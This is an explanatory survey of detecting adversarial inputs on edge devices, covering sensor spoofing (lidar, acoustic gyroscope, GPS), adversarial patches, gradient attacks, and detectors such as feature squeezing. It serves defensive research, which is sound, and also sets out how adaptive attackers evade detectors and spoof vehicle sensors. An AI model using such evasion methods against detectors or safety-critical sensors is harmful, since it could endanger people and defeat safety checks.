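# Detecting adversarial inputs on edge devices, and the limits of detection against attackers who know the detector

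## What an on-device detector is and where it runs

Adversarial input detection means checking a machine-learning model's inputs for signs that someone has manipulated them. The best-known kind of manipulated input is the adversarial example, which is an image, sound clip or series of measurements that an attacker has changed, within some limit, to make the model give a wrong output. The detector is the component that does the checking, and the protected model is the one whose inputs it checks.

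An edge device is a computer that runs the model close to the sensor instead of in a data centre. Fitness bands, doorbell cameras, factory vibration monitors and delivery drones all contain one. The detector and the model usually share one small processor and often one small battery. Research on defending these devices is limited in some areas. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. Roughly a third of the papers on attacks dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the papers on defences did. Detectors that suit small devices exist, but many come from neighbouring fields such as sensor security, and some are newer than the review.

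### From a physical signal to an action

A camera system is one example of the whole path from the world to a decision, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it part by part. Light falls on a grid of photodiodes, each of which builds up electric charge in proportion to the brightness. A converter turns each charge into a number, row by row, and the numbers travel along a cable or a circuit-board trace to the processor. Preprocessing software then subtracts the sensor's dark baseline and fills in missing colours, since each photodiode sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only one of them. It may also reduce noise or adjust contrast. The finished image enters the protected model, which might be an object-finding model that locates people or things in the image. If the model finds a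 person ahead, the control software brakes.

Microphones, accelerometers and pressure sensors process signals in much the same order. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, lists a transducer that turns the physical quantity into an electrical signal, circuits that amplify, filter and digitise it, and an interface that passes the result on.

Nothing in this path checks where the signal came from. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, write the transducer's output as k · f(S), where S is the physical input, f is the sensor's response to it and k is a constant. An attacker who adds a fake signal F changes the output to k · f(S + F). The output is still a single number, and no later stage can separate the two parts. A reading of 30 may be 30 units of real pressure, or 20 real units and 10 injected ones. A detector therefore needs further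 information about what normal inputs look like, how the model responds to this one, what the hardware does while the model runs, or what inputs came before.

### Four places for a detector

A detector placed before the model works on the raw or preprocessed input. Zhang and colleagues put theirs almost at the start of the input path, where it checks the sensor's optically black pixels. Many image sensors contain these pixels, which are photodiodes under a permanent cover that the manufacturer includes to measure the dark baseline. No light reaches them, so their values should hardly vary whatever the camera points at. When an attacker uses electromagnetic interference to corrupt the image on its way to the processor, the interference disturbs these pixels too. In the experiments, the standard deviation of their values averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 with one. Most commercial sensors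 do not give users access to the black pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering part of an ordinary sensor with opaque material. The method cannot detect an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that makes a vision model err, because the patch reaches the camera as ordinary light and does not disturb the covered pixels.

A detector can read the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next, or the confidence of the final answer, but only with access to the model's internals. Paul and Zuzak (2026) point out in *AdvScan* that a device maker who licenses a model as a sealed program file has no such access.

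One detector runs alongside the model and measures how much power a microcontroller draws while the model runs. It then compares this power trace with traces from known normal inputs. The method is based on the idea that an adversarial example causes unusual activity in the network, which leads to unusual power use. The device's owner can take this measurement without inspecting the model's internals.

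A detector that runs after the model can compare the model's outputs over time, along with the sensor readings behind them. If a pedestrian appears in twenty frames, is missing from one and reappears in the next, the gap is more likely a perception error than a real disappearance. Xiao and colleagues note that when a machine steers by its own sensor readings, as a drone does, each reading is partly predictable from the previous action. The detector can then use the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction, as a warning sign.

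### Score, threshold and response

All of these designs have the same form. The detector is a function g(x) that takes an input x, or some measurement that goes with it, and returns a score. The designer picks a threshold τ, and the detector flags the input when g(x) > τ. In Zhang and colleagues' detector, g is the standard deviation of the black pixels, and τ lies between 3.0 and 5.8 depending on the sensor model. Paul and Zuzak use a statistical test whose result shrinks as the input looks less normal, so their detector flags anything below 0.00001. This fits the same form if the sign of the score is reversed.

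Two rates describe how well this works:

- The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, or P(g(x) > τ) for normal x.
- The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, or P(g(x) > τ) for adversarial x.

Raising the threshold τ lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, or leaves them unchanged. A designer who can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% collects normal inputs and sets τ so that 1% of them score above it, which requires no attack data. The measured true positive rate then depends on which attacks the tester tries.

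Even small error rates produce frequent errors on a device that makes many decisions a second. On one of the four sensors that Zhang and colleagues tested, a threshold of 3.026 gave a false positive rate of 2.7% and a true positive rate of 97.3%. At 30 frames a second, that is a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds. The usual remedy is to act only when most of the recent frames agree. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁷ of going undetected for 30 frames in a row, but they treat the frames as independent, which they rarely are. A steady attack signal that is just weak enough to pass once will probably pass again in the next frame, and a steady source of harmless interference will keep raising the same false alarm.

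When the detector flags an input, the device can drop it and wait for the next one, fall back to a safe mode such as hovering or stopping, ask another sensor, or alert a person. The false positive rate that a designer can accept depends on the response, because dropping one video frame does little harm but stopping a vehicle on a motorway is dangerous. An attacker who can trigger the detector at will can also exploit the response, for example to keep a drone on the ground. A milder response is to run more computation on the doubtful input. Benmachiche, Rais and Slimi (2025), in *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection*, describe devices that run a lightweight filter all the time and wake a heavier model only when the filter fires.

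### The hardware, and why detection happens there

The device limits how elaborate g can be. The smallest edge devices are microcontrollers, single chips with a processor and a little memory. Many use Arm's Cortex-M processor designs. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for three typical boards and for the Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card used by hobbyists and in industry. The larger boards in the table below are Jetson models, which have a graphics processor and which NVIDIA sells for robots, drones and smart cameras.

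| Class | Example | Memory | Processor clock | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Three Arm Cortex-M boards | 340 KB to 1 MB | 120 to 216 MHz | Under 1 W, often from a small battery |
| Single-board computer | Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 GB | 2.4 GHz | Several watts |
| Small board with graphics processor | Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 1.7 GHz | 7 to 25 W |
| Large board with graphics processor | Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 2.2 GHz | 15 to 60 W |

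The range extends up to the Jetson T5000, which has 128 GB of memory and draws 40 to 130 watts, according to NVIDIA's *Edge Computing* pages. At the entry level, NVIDIA (2026) has announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which can double its predecessor's inference performance or match it using 40% less power. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2* that the new module will go on sale in the first half of 2027 and still has 8 GB of memory.

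These classes differ far more in memory than in speed. A Raspberry Pi 5 has a clock 11 to 20 times as fast as those of the microcontrollers in the table, but 8,000 to 25,000 times as much memory. One full frame from the five-megapixel camera that Zhang and colleagues used would take about 5 MB at one byte per pixel, several times the memory of any of the three microcontrollers. The detector can use only part of a device's memory, and Benmachiche and colleagues put the usual allowance for anomaly detection on embedded devices below 100 KB.

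Despite these limits, a drone needs to run its detector locally, because sending the data to a large computer elsewhere takes too long. Remote detection may be the right choice for some slow-moving measurements. Dotson notes that local computing lets a robot react without waiting for an answer over the radio. Bandwidth is another obstacle, because the camera above produces some 150 MB of raw pixels every second. Compression would shrink the stream, but it can also erase the faint pixel-level traces that some detectors rely on. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite health care and finance as fields where privacy rules often restrict sending personal data to outside servers. A remote detector also stops working when the connection drops, which an attacker can cause with a radio jammer.

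Local detection adds computing load and also exposes the detector to attackers. Huckelberry and colleagues stress that small devices are often placed where strangers can reach them. Anyone who buys or steals one also gets a copy of the detector.

### Unusual inputs and adversarial inputs

Many of the detectors that run on small devices are anomaly detectors, which learn from normal data and flag whatever is rare. A common choice for microcontrollers is the isolation forest, which repeatedly cuts the data at random values and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a given point from all the others. Points far from the rest take fewer cuts to separate, so they get higher anomaly scores.

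A detector that flags rare inputs can raise false alarms on harmless ones and miss attacks that look normal. Fog, low sun, a scratched lens or a worn bearing produce rare readings without any attack. If the designer set the threshold using data from clear days, the false positive rate holds only for clear days. Normal readings also drift as hardware ages and surroundings change, and Benmachiche and colleagues found few workable methods for adapting to that drift on the device itself.

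The opposite error matters more for security. An attacker with a specific goal looks for an input x′ that stays close to some ordinary input x and makes the protected model give a wrong answer. If the device runs a detector, the attacker can also require g(x′) ≤ τ, so that the detector accepts x′. An input can cause a wrong answer without looking rare. Xiao and colleagues define a spoofed sensor as one that produces "seemingly legitimate but erroneous measurements", and an anomaly detector is designed to accept measurements that seem legitimate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors for image models and concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Benmachiche and colleagues report that the literature on embedded anomaly detectors contains almost no tests against adversarial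 inputs.

### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker can add that third condition depends on what they know about g. Carlini and Wagner, building on earlier work, distinguished three levels of knowledge that researchers have used since.

A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and designs adversarial examples against the protected model alone. Any useful detector should stop this attacker. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and its training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker can train a surrogate model that imitates the detector, design inputs that pass the surrogate, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also pass the real detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector, including all its parameters, and can search directly for inputs that both fool the model and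 pass the detector. Limited- and perfect-knowledge attackers are called adaptive attackers because they design inputs with the detector in mind.

It makes sense to test a detector against standard attacks first, because if they get past it, there is no need for cleverer ones. The perfect-knowledge attack comes next, and if it fails, the limited-knowledge attack will fail too, because it gives the attacker strictly less to work with. The limited-knowledge level is therefore worth testing only when the detector stops standard attacks but not the perfect-knowledge attack.

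A detection rate means little unless the reader knows what level of attacker knowledge it assumes. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength, frequency and direction of a plain interference signal, but did not search for signals that leave the covered black pixels unchanged. For a better-informed attacker, they offer a probability argument. Suppose the injected signal raises the value of a black pixel by δ, and N(z) is the probability that normal noise stays at or below z. The attacker then stays within the detection threshold θ in a single row with probability N(θ − δ), and in all r manipulated rows with probability N(θ − δ)ʳ. If the chance per row is 99%, it falls to 37% over 100 rows and to about 0.004% over 1,000. The argument assumes that the rows are roughly independent, and that any signal strong enough to spoil the image also changes the black pixels. An adaptive attacker would try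 to break the second assumption first, and could take their time testing signals on a camera of the same model.

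## The attacks these detectors are built to catch

An attacker can interfere at several points between the scene and the model's decision. Someone who can write directly into the data controls every number the model receives, while someone who can only stick a pattern on a road sign needs one that still works as the light, distance and camera position change. The traces an attack leaves depend largely on how precisely the attacker controls the input.

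### Changing the digital input

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) adds to the definition of an adversarial example the requirement that a person would still give the changed input x′ the same label as the original x. Most researchers limit the change to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and measure the distance in one of three ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of values that changed. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.03 lets each pixel change by about 8 of the usual 255 steps, which is hard to see.

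A simple linear model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 readings by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. The attacker raises each reading that has a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers each one that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by only √1,000 × 0.0003, or about 0.0095. The attack is therefore about 32 times as effective as noise that looks equally strong, and the ratio grows with the number of readings. For the same reason, a detector can't simply measure how noisy an input is.

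Neural networks aren't linear, but over short distances they behave almost as if they were. The gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input value, then plays the role of the weights. Paul and Zuzak tested their power-based detector on three standard attacks that use it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y))

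Here F is the model, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves by the full ε, as in the linear example. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A single large step can miss, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

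xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(F(xₜ), y)))

If a value differs from its original by more than ε, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. This attack usually works better against hardened models, but it needs more computation.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, instead of fixing the size of the change in advance. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖ₚ + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(M(x′) − Fₖ(x′), 0)

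and keeps all values of x′ between 0 and 1. Fₖ is the model's score for the wrong label k that the attacker wants, and M is the highest score among all the other labels. The second term falls to zero once k has the top score, and after that only the size of the change counts. The constant c sets the balance between the two goals. The search is slow, but it can produce changes that get past defences the quicker methods fail against.

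All three attacks set an exact number for every input value, and those numbers have to reach the model intact. If the attacker printed the altered image and held it up to a camera, the lens, sensor noise and preprocessing would change most of the values again. The attacker therefore has to insert the values after the sensor, for example through a compromised driver or an application that accepts image files from outside. Paul and Zuzak assume an attacker who can submit inputs through software but has no physical or administrative access to the device. This attacker either gets the model's parameters from its owner or trains a surrogate model by querying the device. Such an attacker is plausible for a device that accepts files over a network, but less so for a camera wired directly to its processor, where anyone able to overwrite the pixels could probably overwrite the model's output too.

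### Changing the scene

An attacker can use an adversarial patch without access to the device. The attacker changes only one small region of the image, but can change it by any amount. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) lists several early results, including a printed square from 2019, 40 centimetres wide, that people held or wore. The square cut one object detector's average precision on people, a measure that combines missed people and false detections, from 100% to 25.5%.

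A patch that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves. Attackers deal with this by optimising over many views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. They look for the patch p that maximises

E[L(F(t(x, p)), y)]

where t pastes the patch into a scene x and applies a random change of distance, angle, lighting or blur, and E is the average over many such scenes and changes. In each round, the attacker's software generates a batch of views, works out how each pixel of the patch affects the average loss, and adjusts the patch accordingly. Fine details that help from only one angle average out, which leaves bold shapes and strong contrasts. Fooling a stereo camera is harder because the pattern must look consistent from both lenses. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) handles this by covering a whole object with the pattern and rendering it in three dimensions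 for both lenses.

Calculating the gradient requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internals. MohajerAnsari and colleagues had only black-box access, so they saw just the model's outputs. Their program tries random variations of a patch, shifts the patch towards those that lower the model's confidence, and enlarges it only when progress stalls. They counted an attack as a success if the model's confidence in the original object fell by at least 0.25 and ended below 0.10. On digital images, the attack succeeded 77.5% of the time against YOLOv5, with a median patch size of 8.3% of the image and about 1,080 queries. It succeeded 59.1% of the time against YOLOS, which uses a transformer architecture. These patches were made for individual images, so the rates are weak evidence of how well a single printed patch would work all day, though printed patches in a small trial caused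 errors from several viewpoints.

Some patterns exploit the geometry of the camera system instead of a particular model. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and its software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right one. The sideways shift d between the two, measured in pixels, gives the depth as f · B / d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains how repetition confuses this. If C(x, d) is the mismatch when the software pairs pixel x at shift d, then on a pattern that repeats every s pixels

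C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for every whole number n. The software can't tell which stripe in one image belongs to which stripe in the other. Take f = 1,000 pixels, B = 0.3 metres and an object 10 metres away, so that the true shift is 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 6 pixels, an error of one stripe puts the object at 8.3 or 12.5 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announced a demonstration of this effect in September. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system calculated that part of the patterned vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Ordinary fences can cause the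 same error, so it is a safety problem even without an attacker.

The announcement gives no success rates or error sizes, so the effect's reliability is hard to judge. It says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. In DepthVanish, however, a patch with a plain repeated pattern had almost no effect: the model estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The more effective patches had regular gaps in the pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise identified dense hollow areas and repeated blocks as two of the three most important features. The pattern's structure and placement apparently matter as well as its repetition.

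Damage to the camera can have a similar effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch in front of one lens of a commercial stereo camera made it measure a surface as about 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away, even though the other lens was clean.

### Making a sensor report false readings

Signal injection acts on the sensor physically, so the attacker needs to understand the sensor but not necessarily the model. Lidar is the most studied target. It measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and an attacker can overwrite the real returns with stronger pulses. Depending on their timing, the attacker's pulses make false objects appear or erase real ones. According to *ATLAS* (2026), an attacker at the roadside can do this knowing only the sensor's scan pattern, which is public.

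Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, and some also use pulse fingerprinting, which accepts a return only if the gap between two pulses matches the one the sensor sent. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) showed that fingerprinting is only a partial defence, because a fast enough stream of false pulses will match the gap by chance. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. On three commercial lidars, the attack removed over 96% of the measured points within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Against a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, removal succeeded at least 96% of the time, down to the braking distance of 20 metres.

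Sato and colleagues also tested the removal attack on a vehicle running the driving software Autoware, at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV. They demonstrated the laser attack at road speed and the resulting collision at walking speed, but did not demonstrate a collision at road speed. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a successful removal leads to a crash only if the attacker keeps it up without interruption and the vehicle relies on lidar more than on its other sensors.

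Sound can disturb motion sensors. A gyroscope on a chip contains a tiny vibrating mass, and sound near the mass's natural frequency shakes it as if the device were turning. *Siren Song* (2025) describes the same weakness in accelerometers, whose reading becomes the real acceleration plus a false one caused by the sound. The sensor samples the false signal far more slowly than the sound vibrates, which makes a fast vibration look like a slow one. A 5,001-hertz tone sampled 1,000 times a second, for example, produces the same numbers as a 1-hertz swing, and the control software treats it as real movement.

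In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used false gyroscope readings to make a drone follow the wrong person. The drone's camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that cancels out the drone's movements. The false readings make the gimbal correct for a rotation that never happened, which turns the camera. The tracking software expects objects to move smoothly from frame to frame, so after a sudden shift it may pick up a different person close to where it expected the original one. In simulations with five tracking programs, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost every target in another 18.6%. Programs that also compare the targets' appearance were often easier to switch, because they held on to the wrong person instead of losing track. On a commercial drone, the attack had an overall success rate of 95.5%.

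In the flight tests, the researchers attached the sound source to the drone, so a real attacker would have to handle the drone beforehand. They also tried a loudspeaker that didn't touch the drone, but only with the drone on a test stand. The trackers' confidence stayed about the same before and after the switch. This is more worrying for detection, because a detector that watches only for low confidence would have missed the switch.

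Microphones built on chips respond slightly to light. If a laser's brightness follows the waveform of a spoken command, the microphone produces much the same electrical signal as it would for speech, and a voice assistant may obey a command that nobody nearby can hear. GPS spoofing works because satellite signals are weak at ground level and the standard civilian signal carries no proof of where it came from. A receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, so a stronger transmitter can make it calculate a false position by imitating the satellites with slightly different timing. If the false position drifts slowly away from the true one, no single reading looks like a jump.

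### Replaying or impersonating a sensor

Many sensors send their readings over a wire or a short-range radio link without authentication. An attacker with access to the link can pose as the sensor and send any numbers they like, or record an hour of normal readings and play them back later. Replayed readings are hard to catch because each one is genuine. A vibration monitor that receives last week's data from a healthy machine has nothing unusual to flag, even if the bearing is now failing. Only the timing is wrong, since old readings don't respond to what the machine is doing now.

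Signing each message with a secret key and a counter stops both attacks on the link, because the attacker can't sign new messages and old ones have an outdated counter. Signing doesn't help against signal injection, where the real sensor signs the false reading. Replay can also happen before the signal reaches the sensor. Sato and colleagues describe an early lidar attack that recorded the sensor's own laser pulses and sent them back. The copies always arrived late, so the attack could never make an object appear closer than the attacker, which made it less dangerous to a moving car.

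### How far the attacks work on commercial products

An attack's success in the laboratory is a poor guide to how well it works on commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, but for years afterwards, any study that tested commercial cars tested only one model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from best-selling brands. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide stop and speed limit signs from recognition systems, prepared each attack on two surrogate models, and drove every car past every suitable sign three times. Of the 30 combinations of car and altered sign, 28 never worked and two, both involving stop signs and the same car, worked every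 time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when they transferred the attacks between models.

One possible reason is that, as Wang and colleagues found, three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if they had detected it for only one second. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. If it has a 90% chance at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The same memory helps attacks that make a false sign appear, because they need to succeed only once. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, they succeed 65% of the time.

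Sign memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that was vulnerable to two of them had it. Poor transfer from the surrogate models to the cars' own software probably explains much of the gap. Manufacturers can't rely on that protection, since the two attacks that succeeded worked every time.

Patterns aimed at drones show a similar drop. A drone that follows a person judges distance by how large the person appears. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make the tracking software lock on to a smaller area, so the drone flies closer. When the researchers knew the tracking model and carried the drone by hand to imitate its flight, their best patterns brought it within half a metre every time. Against three commercial drones whose software they didn't know, only one of the patterns worked.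 In ten flights per drone, it crashed the DJI Neo six times and the HoverAir eight times. The larger DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but in six flights it came within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun.

### What a detector can notice

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that jamming a lidar with bright light is easy but causes abrupt changes in the density of measured points, while injecting false objects is stealthier but needs precise aim and timing. Comparing sensors can reveal some of the stealthier attacks. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar points to shift a robot's estimate of its own position, then detected the attack by using motion sensors to estimate the position separately.

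*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker can use a mirror to make a lidar report an object that the camera doesn't see. Darkness or an obstructed view can cause the same mismatch, so a detector that treats every mismatch as an attack will raise false alarms.

| Attack | What it may leave to notice | Kind of detector that looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the digital input | Faint patterns in the data, unusual activity in the model, unusual power use | Tests of the input or the model's reaction, power monitoring |
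| Adversarial patch | A small region with an outsized effect on the answer | Patch detector |
| Repeating pattern in front of a stereo camera | Several equally good matches between the two images | Check inside the depth software |
| Lidar jamming | Abrupt change in the density of points | Statistical check of each scan |
| False or missing lidar returns | Objects that only one sensor reports, or a position that doesn't fit the measured motion | Comparison with cameras, radar or motion sensors |
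| Sound on motion sensors | Reported rotation that doesn't match the camera's view | Comparison of sensors, residual check |
| Light on microphones | A voice on one microphone that the others don't pick up | Comparison of microphones |
| GPS spoofing | Drift away from the position that the motion sensors imply, unusual signal strength | Residual check, radio signal check |
| Replayed or impersonated sensor | Readings that don't respond to the device's actions, or an outdated message counter | Residual check, message authentication |

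## Detectors that test the input or the model's reaction to it

Most research on adversarial examples concerns small changes to digital images, which a detector can look for in three ways. It can examine the statistics of the input, check whether the model's output changes when it is given a simplified copy, or examine the activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. Each method assumes that adversarial inputs differ from normal ones in a particular way, and an attacker who can craft an input without that difference can usually evade the detector.

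### Statistics of the input

Attacks that follow the gradient tend to add fine patterns that ordinary photographs lack, even when nobody can see them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, built a detector that looks for these patterns without consulting the protected model at all. Their software reduces each image to 51 numbers:

- Nine describe the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and the software measures how much energy falls into the low, middle and high bands and how evenly it spreads.
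- Another 39 describe how sharply, and in which direction, brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Of these, 36 form a histogram of directions.
- Two give the density of edges and the average response to a set of texture filters.
- The last is a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. Yang and colleagues trained three types, with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters. One is a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Its roughly 5,400 parameters take up 22 KB as 32-bit numbers, which would fit on a microcontroller, but computing the features takes more memory. A plain Fourier transform of a 224 × 224 image produces about 50,000 complex numbers, which fill 400 KB, and the last feature also needs stored data about the reference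 set.

The tests covered the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. When training and testing used the same attack, the classifiers labelled 97.8% to 99.85% of images correctly. On attacks they hadn't been trained on, their reported accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%. Yang and colleagues write that they kept DAmageNet for testing only, but their tables include detectors trained on it, so it's unclear how independent that test was.

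The 86.2% came from the neural network trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested on DAmageNet. Even in that test, a random adversarial image had a 99.2% chance of scoring higher than a random normal one. The scores separated the two groups well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Setting the threshold from normal images alone might avoid much of that loss.

Because half of the test images were adversarial, an accuracy of 99.75% could mean a false positive rate anywhere from 0 to 0.5%. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 0.5% would produce a false alarm about every seven seconds.

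Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear classifier can separate adversarial images from normal ones. They take one image and its altered copy and draw a boundary halfway between them. This works for any two different points, but it doesn't show that a single boundary works for all images.

This method relies on manipulation leaving a mark on an image's statistics that normal images don't have. Sensor noise at night or heavy compression could leave a similar mark on a harmless image. An attacker could also search for a change that fools the model while keeping the 51 statistics close to normal. None of the attacks in the main experiments did this.

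The detector already does worse on fainter changes. In a test with images designed to make vision-language models ignore their safety rules, its accuracy was 98.2% when the attacker could change the pixels freely, but 86.8% when each pixel could change by at most 16 of 255 steps. A small adversarial patch might also evade the detector, because it barely changes averages taken over the whole image. This is one reason patch detectors usually search region by region.

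### Answers that change when the input is simplified

An adversarial example often depends on exact pixel values, so it may stop working when those values change a little. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used this fragility as a test. The device runs the model on the input x and again on a simplified, or squeezed, copy q(x). It then compares the two lists of class probabilities, p(x) and p(q(x)):

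s(x) = ‖p(x) − p(q(x))‖₁

This score adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when the model switches from 100% for one class to 100% for another. Suppose the model gives a normal photograph 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog" before squeezing, and 92% and 8% after. The score is 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. If an adversarial copy gets 10% and 90% before squeezing, and 80% and 20% after, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

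Xu and colleagues tried three ways of squeezing. Rounding each pixel to fewer brightness levels removes small changes to many pixels. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours removes large changes to a few pixels. The third method, non-local smoothing, averages similar-looking patches from a wider area. A detector that combines several squeezers takes the highest of their scores. Each squeezer needs one extra run of the protected model.

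| Images | Squeezers | Model runs per input | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Rounding, median | 3 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) | Rounding, median, non-local | 4 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | Rounding, median, non-local | 4 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

If the model takes a thirtieth of a second per frame, adding three squeezers cuts the rate from 30 frames a second to 7.5, even if the squeezing takes no time. But the designer doesn't have to retrain the model or collect attack data. The idea also extends beyond images. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which lowering a recording's sampling rate helped against adversarial voice commands.

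The table gives averages, but results differ widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught 98% to 100% of the Carlini-Wagner examples but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that this simpler attack makes larger changes, which survive the squeezing. Chattopadhyay and colleagues likewise observe that each vision defence tends to work against particular types of attack and that none covers them all.

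An attacker can exploit this without targeting the squeezing at all. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, turned up a single setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. In the version described earlier, the attack stops pushing once the wrong label k has the top score. Sharma and Chen used

f(x′) = max(M(x′) − Fₖ(x′), −κ)

so that the search continues until the wrong label leads by κ. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker's target was the label that the model considered least likely. With κ = 10, no example got past the combined detector, and with κ = 70 all of them did. The average change to the image grew about elevenfold in L2 distance, though Sharma and Chen judged that the images would still pass as examples of their original class.

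He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an attack that took the squeezing into account. Their search ran two copies of the model, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and followed the gradients of both. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so they restarted the search from several random points and kept only the results that still worked after rounding. The attack beat a combination of rounding and median smoothing on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, where a lower score means the detector treats an image as more normal.

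Xu and colleagues replied with their own tests on MNIST. The attack by He and colleagues had aimed for a score below 0.3076, but the final version of the detector used a stricter threshold of 0.0029. At that threshold, the attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 24% when the target was the least likely label. Many of the successful images were obviously altered. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate fell to between 0% and 1%.

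They also made the rounding point random, which cut the 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible rounding points at once raised it to 46.5%, but the changes were even more visible.

This reply may not hold for cameras. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so squeezing hardly affects normal images and the threshold can be tiny. On CIFAR-10 the threshold had to be 1.14, almost 400 times as high, which lets an attacker's image react much more strongly to squeezing without being flagged. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on colour photographs.

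### Inputs that a trained copier can't reproduce

A related method replaces the fixed squeezer with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. The designer trains the autoencoder A on normal data only, and the detector measures the reconstruction error:

r(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖

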